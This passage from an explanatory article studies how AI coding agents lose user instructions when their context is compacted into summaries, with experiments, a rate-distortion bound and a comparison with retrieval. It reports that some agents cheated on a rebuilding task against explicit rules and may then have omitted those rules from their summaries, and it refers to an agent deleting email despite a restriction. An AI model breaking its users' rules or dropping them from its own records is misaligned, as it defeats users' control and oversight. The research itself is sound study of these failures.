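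The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the model had been explicitly asked to include constraints. Once a summary had left out a rule, nothing else in the context restated it. Part of the increase is probably due to which models reached a tenth or thirtieth compaction, because GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

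Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules cannot have prompted them. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to omit the rules, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary still contained them. It classified 19% as missing, but the share depended heavily on the kind of constraint.

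| Kind of instruction | Dropped from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

So instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were about six times as likely to disappear as feature requirements. An agent that forgets a feature may still find it in the files it has written, which is probably why benchmark scores hold up. But a file that the agent must not touch looks like any other file, so an agent that forgets the instruction can't recover it by looking at the file.

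Nearly two thirds of the more vulnerable instructions still survived, far more than the 17% in CONPACT. The real sessions used other models, and users may have stated their instructions later in the session or more than once. The real sessions are better evidence of how often current coding agents lose such instructions, although 44 sessions is a small sample.

### Ten bits for a 20-bit answer

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat an agent's memory as a rate-distortion problem. The memory can keep at most B bits about the history, and the distortion is the error on whatever question comes later. If the answer needs more bits than the memory holds, some errors are unavoidable. Their lower bound on the chance of a wrong answer is

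Pₑ ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂ N,

where H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer Y for someone who knows only the question Q, and N is the number of possible answers.

Suppose the answer is one of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely reference numbers. Specifying it takes 20 bits, and the memory has kept ten, so ten bits of uncertainty remain. Someone could remove that uncertainty by telling the agent whether its answer is right, which takes at most one bit, and giving the correct number whenever it is wrong, which takes at most 20. If Pₑ is the probability that the agent is wrong, then 10 ≤ 1 + 20Pₑ, so the agent must be wrong at least 9/20, or 45%, of the time.

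For a single number, the true error rate is much higher than the bound. Ten bits narrow a million possibilities to about 1,000, so a guess is right about once in 1,000 times. The bound is more realistic for a memory that holds many such numbers, with an average of ten bits for each. Such a memory could store half of them exactly and be wrong about nearly all the rest, for an error rate of about 50%.

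The bound applies better to a database key or a long error message than to Yue's instruction. Whether the agent may delete an email without asking is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes one bit, which fits in even the smallest summary. The difficulty is knowing to keep that bit when writing the summary.

### Choosing before the question arrives

An agent's history might contain 1,000 independent yes-or-no details, any one of which may decide the next step. If the agent knew which detail would matter before writing its summary, it would need to keep only one bit. Otherwise, it needs 1,000 bits to be sure of answering correctly. With 500 bits, the best possible code would still get 11% of the details wrong, by the formula for yes-or-no data.

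Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a summary written without knowing the question needs as many extra bits as it takes to identify the question. That would be only about ten bits here, which is far too low when the details are independent. Tirmazi and colleagues describe an exactly equivalent problem in which one person sees the history and sends a single message, and a second person receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The smallest summary that achieves a given error rate is as long as the shortest message that does so.

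Real summaries can be far from that optimum. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a history containing 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was among them. A database filter of the kind that Guo and Li analysed does this job well. Answers based on the service's summary were little better than guesses, and included many more errors than those from a filter of the same size. The kind of question was known in advance, and the same number of bits could have held much more of the needed information, so much of the loss came from how the service wrote its summary.

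An agent that works only from its summaries also can't recover what a summary leaves out, because the material for the next summary no longer contains it. A reversible memory keeps the original history in an archive and searches it when a question comes up, so the agent chooses what to read after it knows what it needs.

Colaco and Lahjouji compared summarising with retrieval in a small experiment. A model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document in pieces and then had to recall 12 facts from it. When it repeatedly replaced its notes with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it compacted most often. When it could retrieve the original pieces, it recalled about 95% however often it compacted. The system stored the entire document, so the experiment limited only how much the model read at once. A stronger model would probably write better summaries.

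Retrieval works better for facts than for standing rules. When a user asks about a reference number, the agent knows what to search for, but deleting an email gives it no cue to look for a restriction the user wrote 100,000 tokens earlier. The agent would have to search for restrictions before every action, and it has little reason to look for one it has forgotten. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve benchmark scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores do not show whether any agent used the file to recover a rule.

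A separate list keeps the rules in view at every step, so the agent doesn't have to search for them, but it still has to follow them. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool had no approval step of its own. A tool that required the user's confirmation before deleting anything would enforce the instruction even if the agent had lost it.
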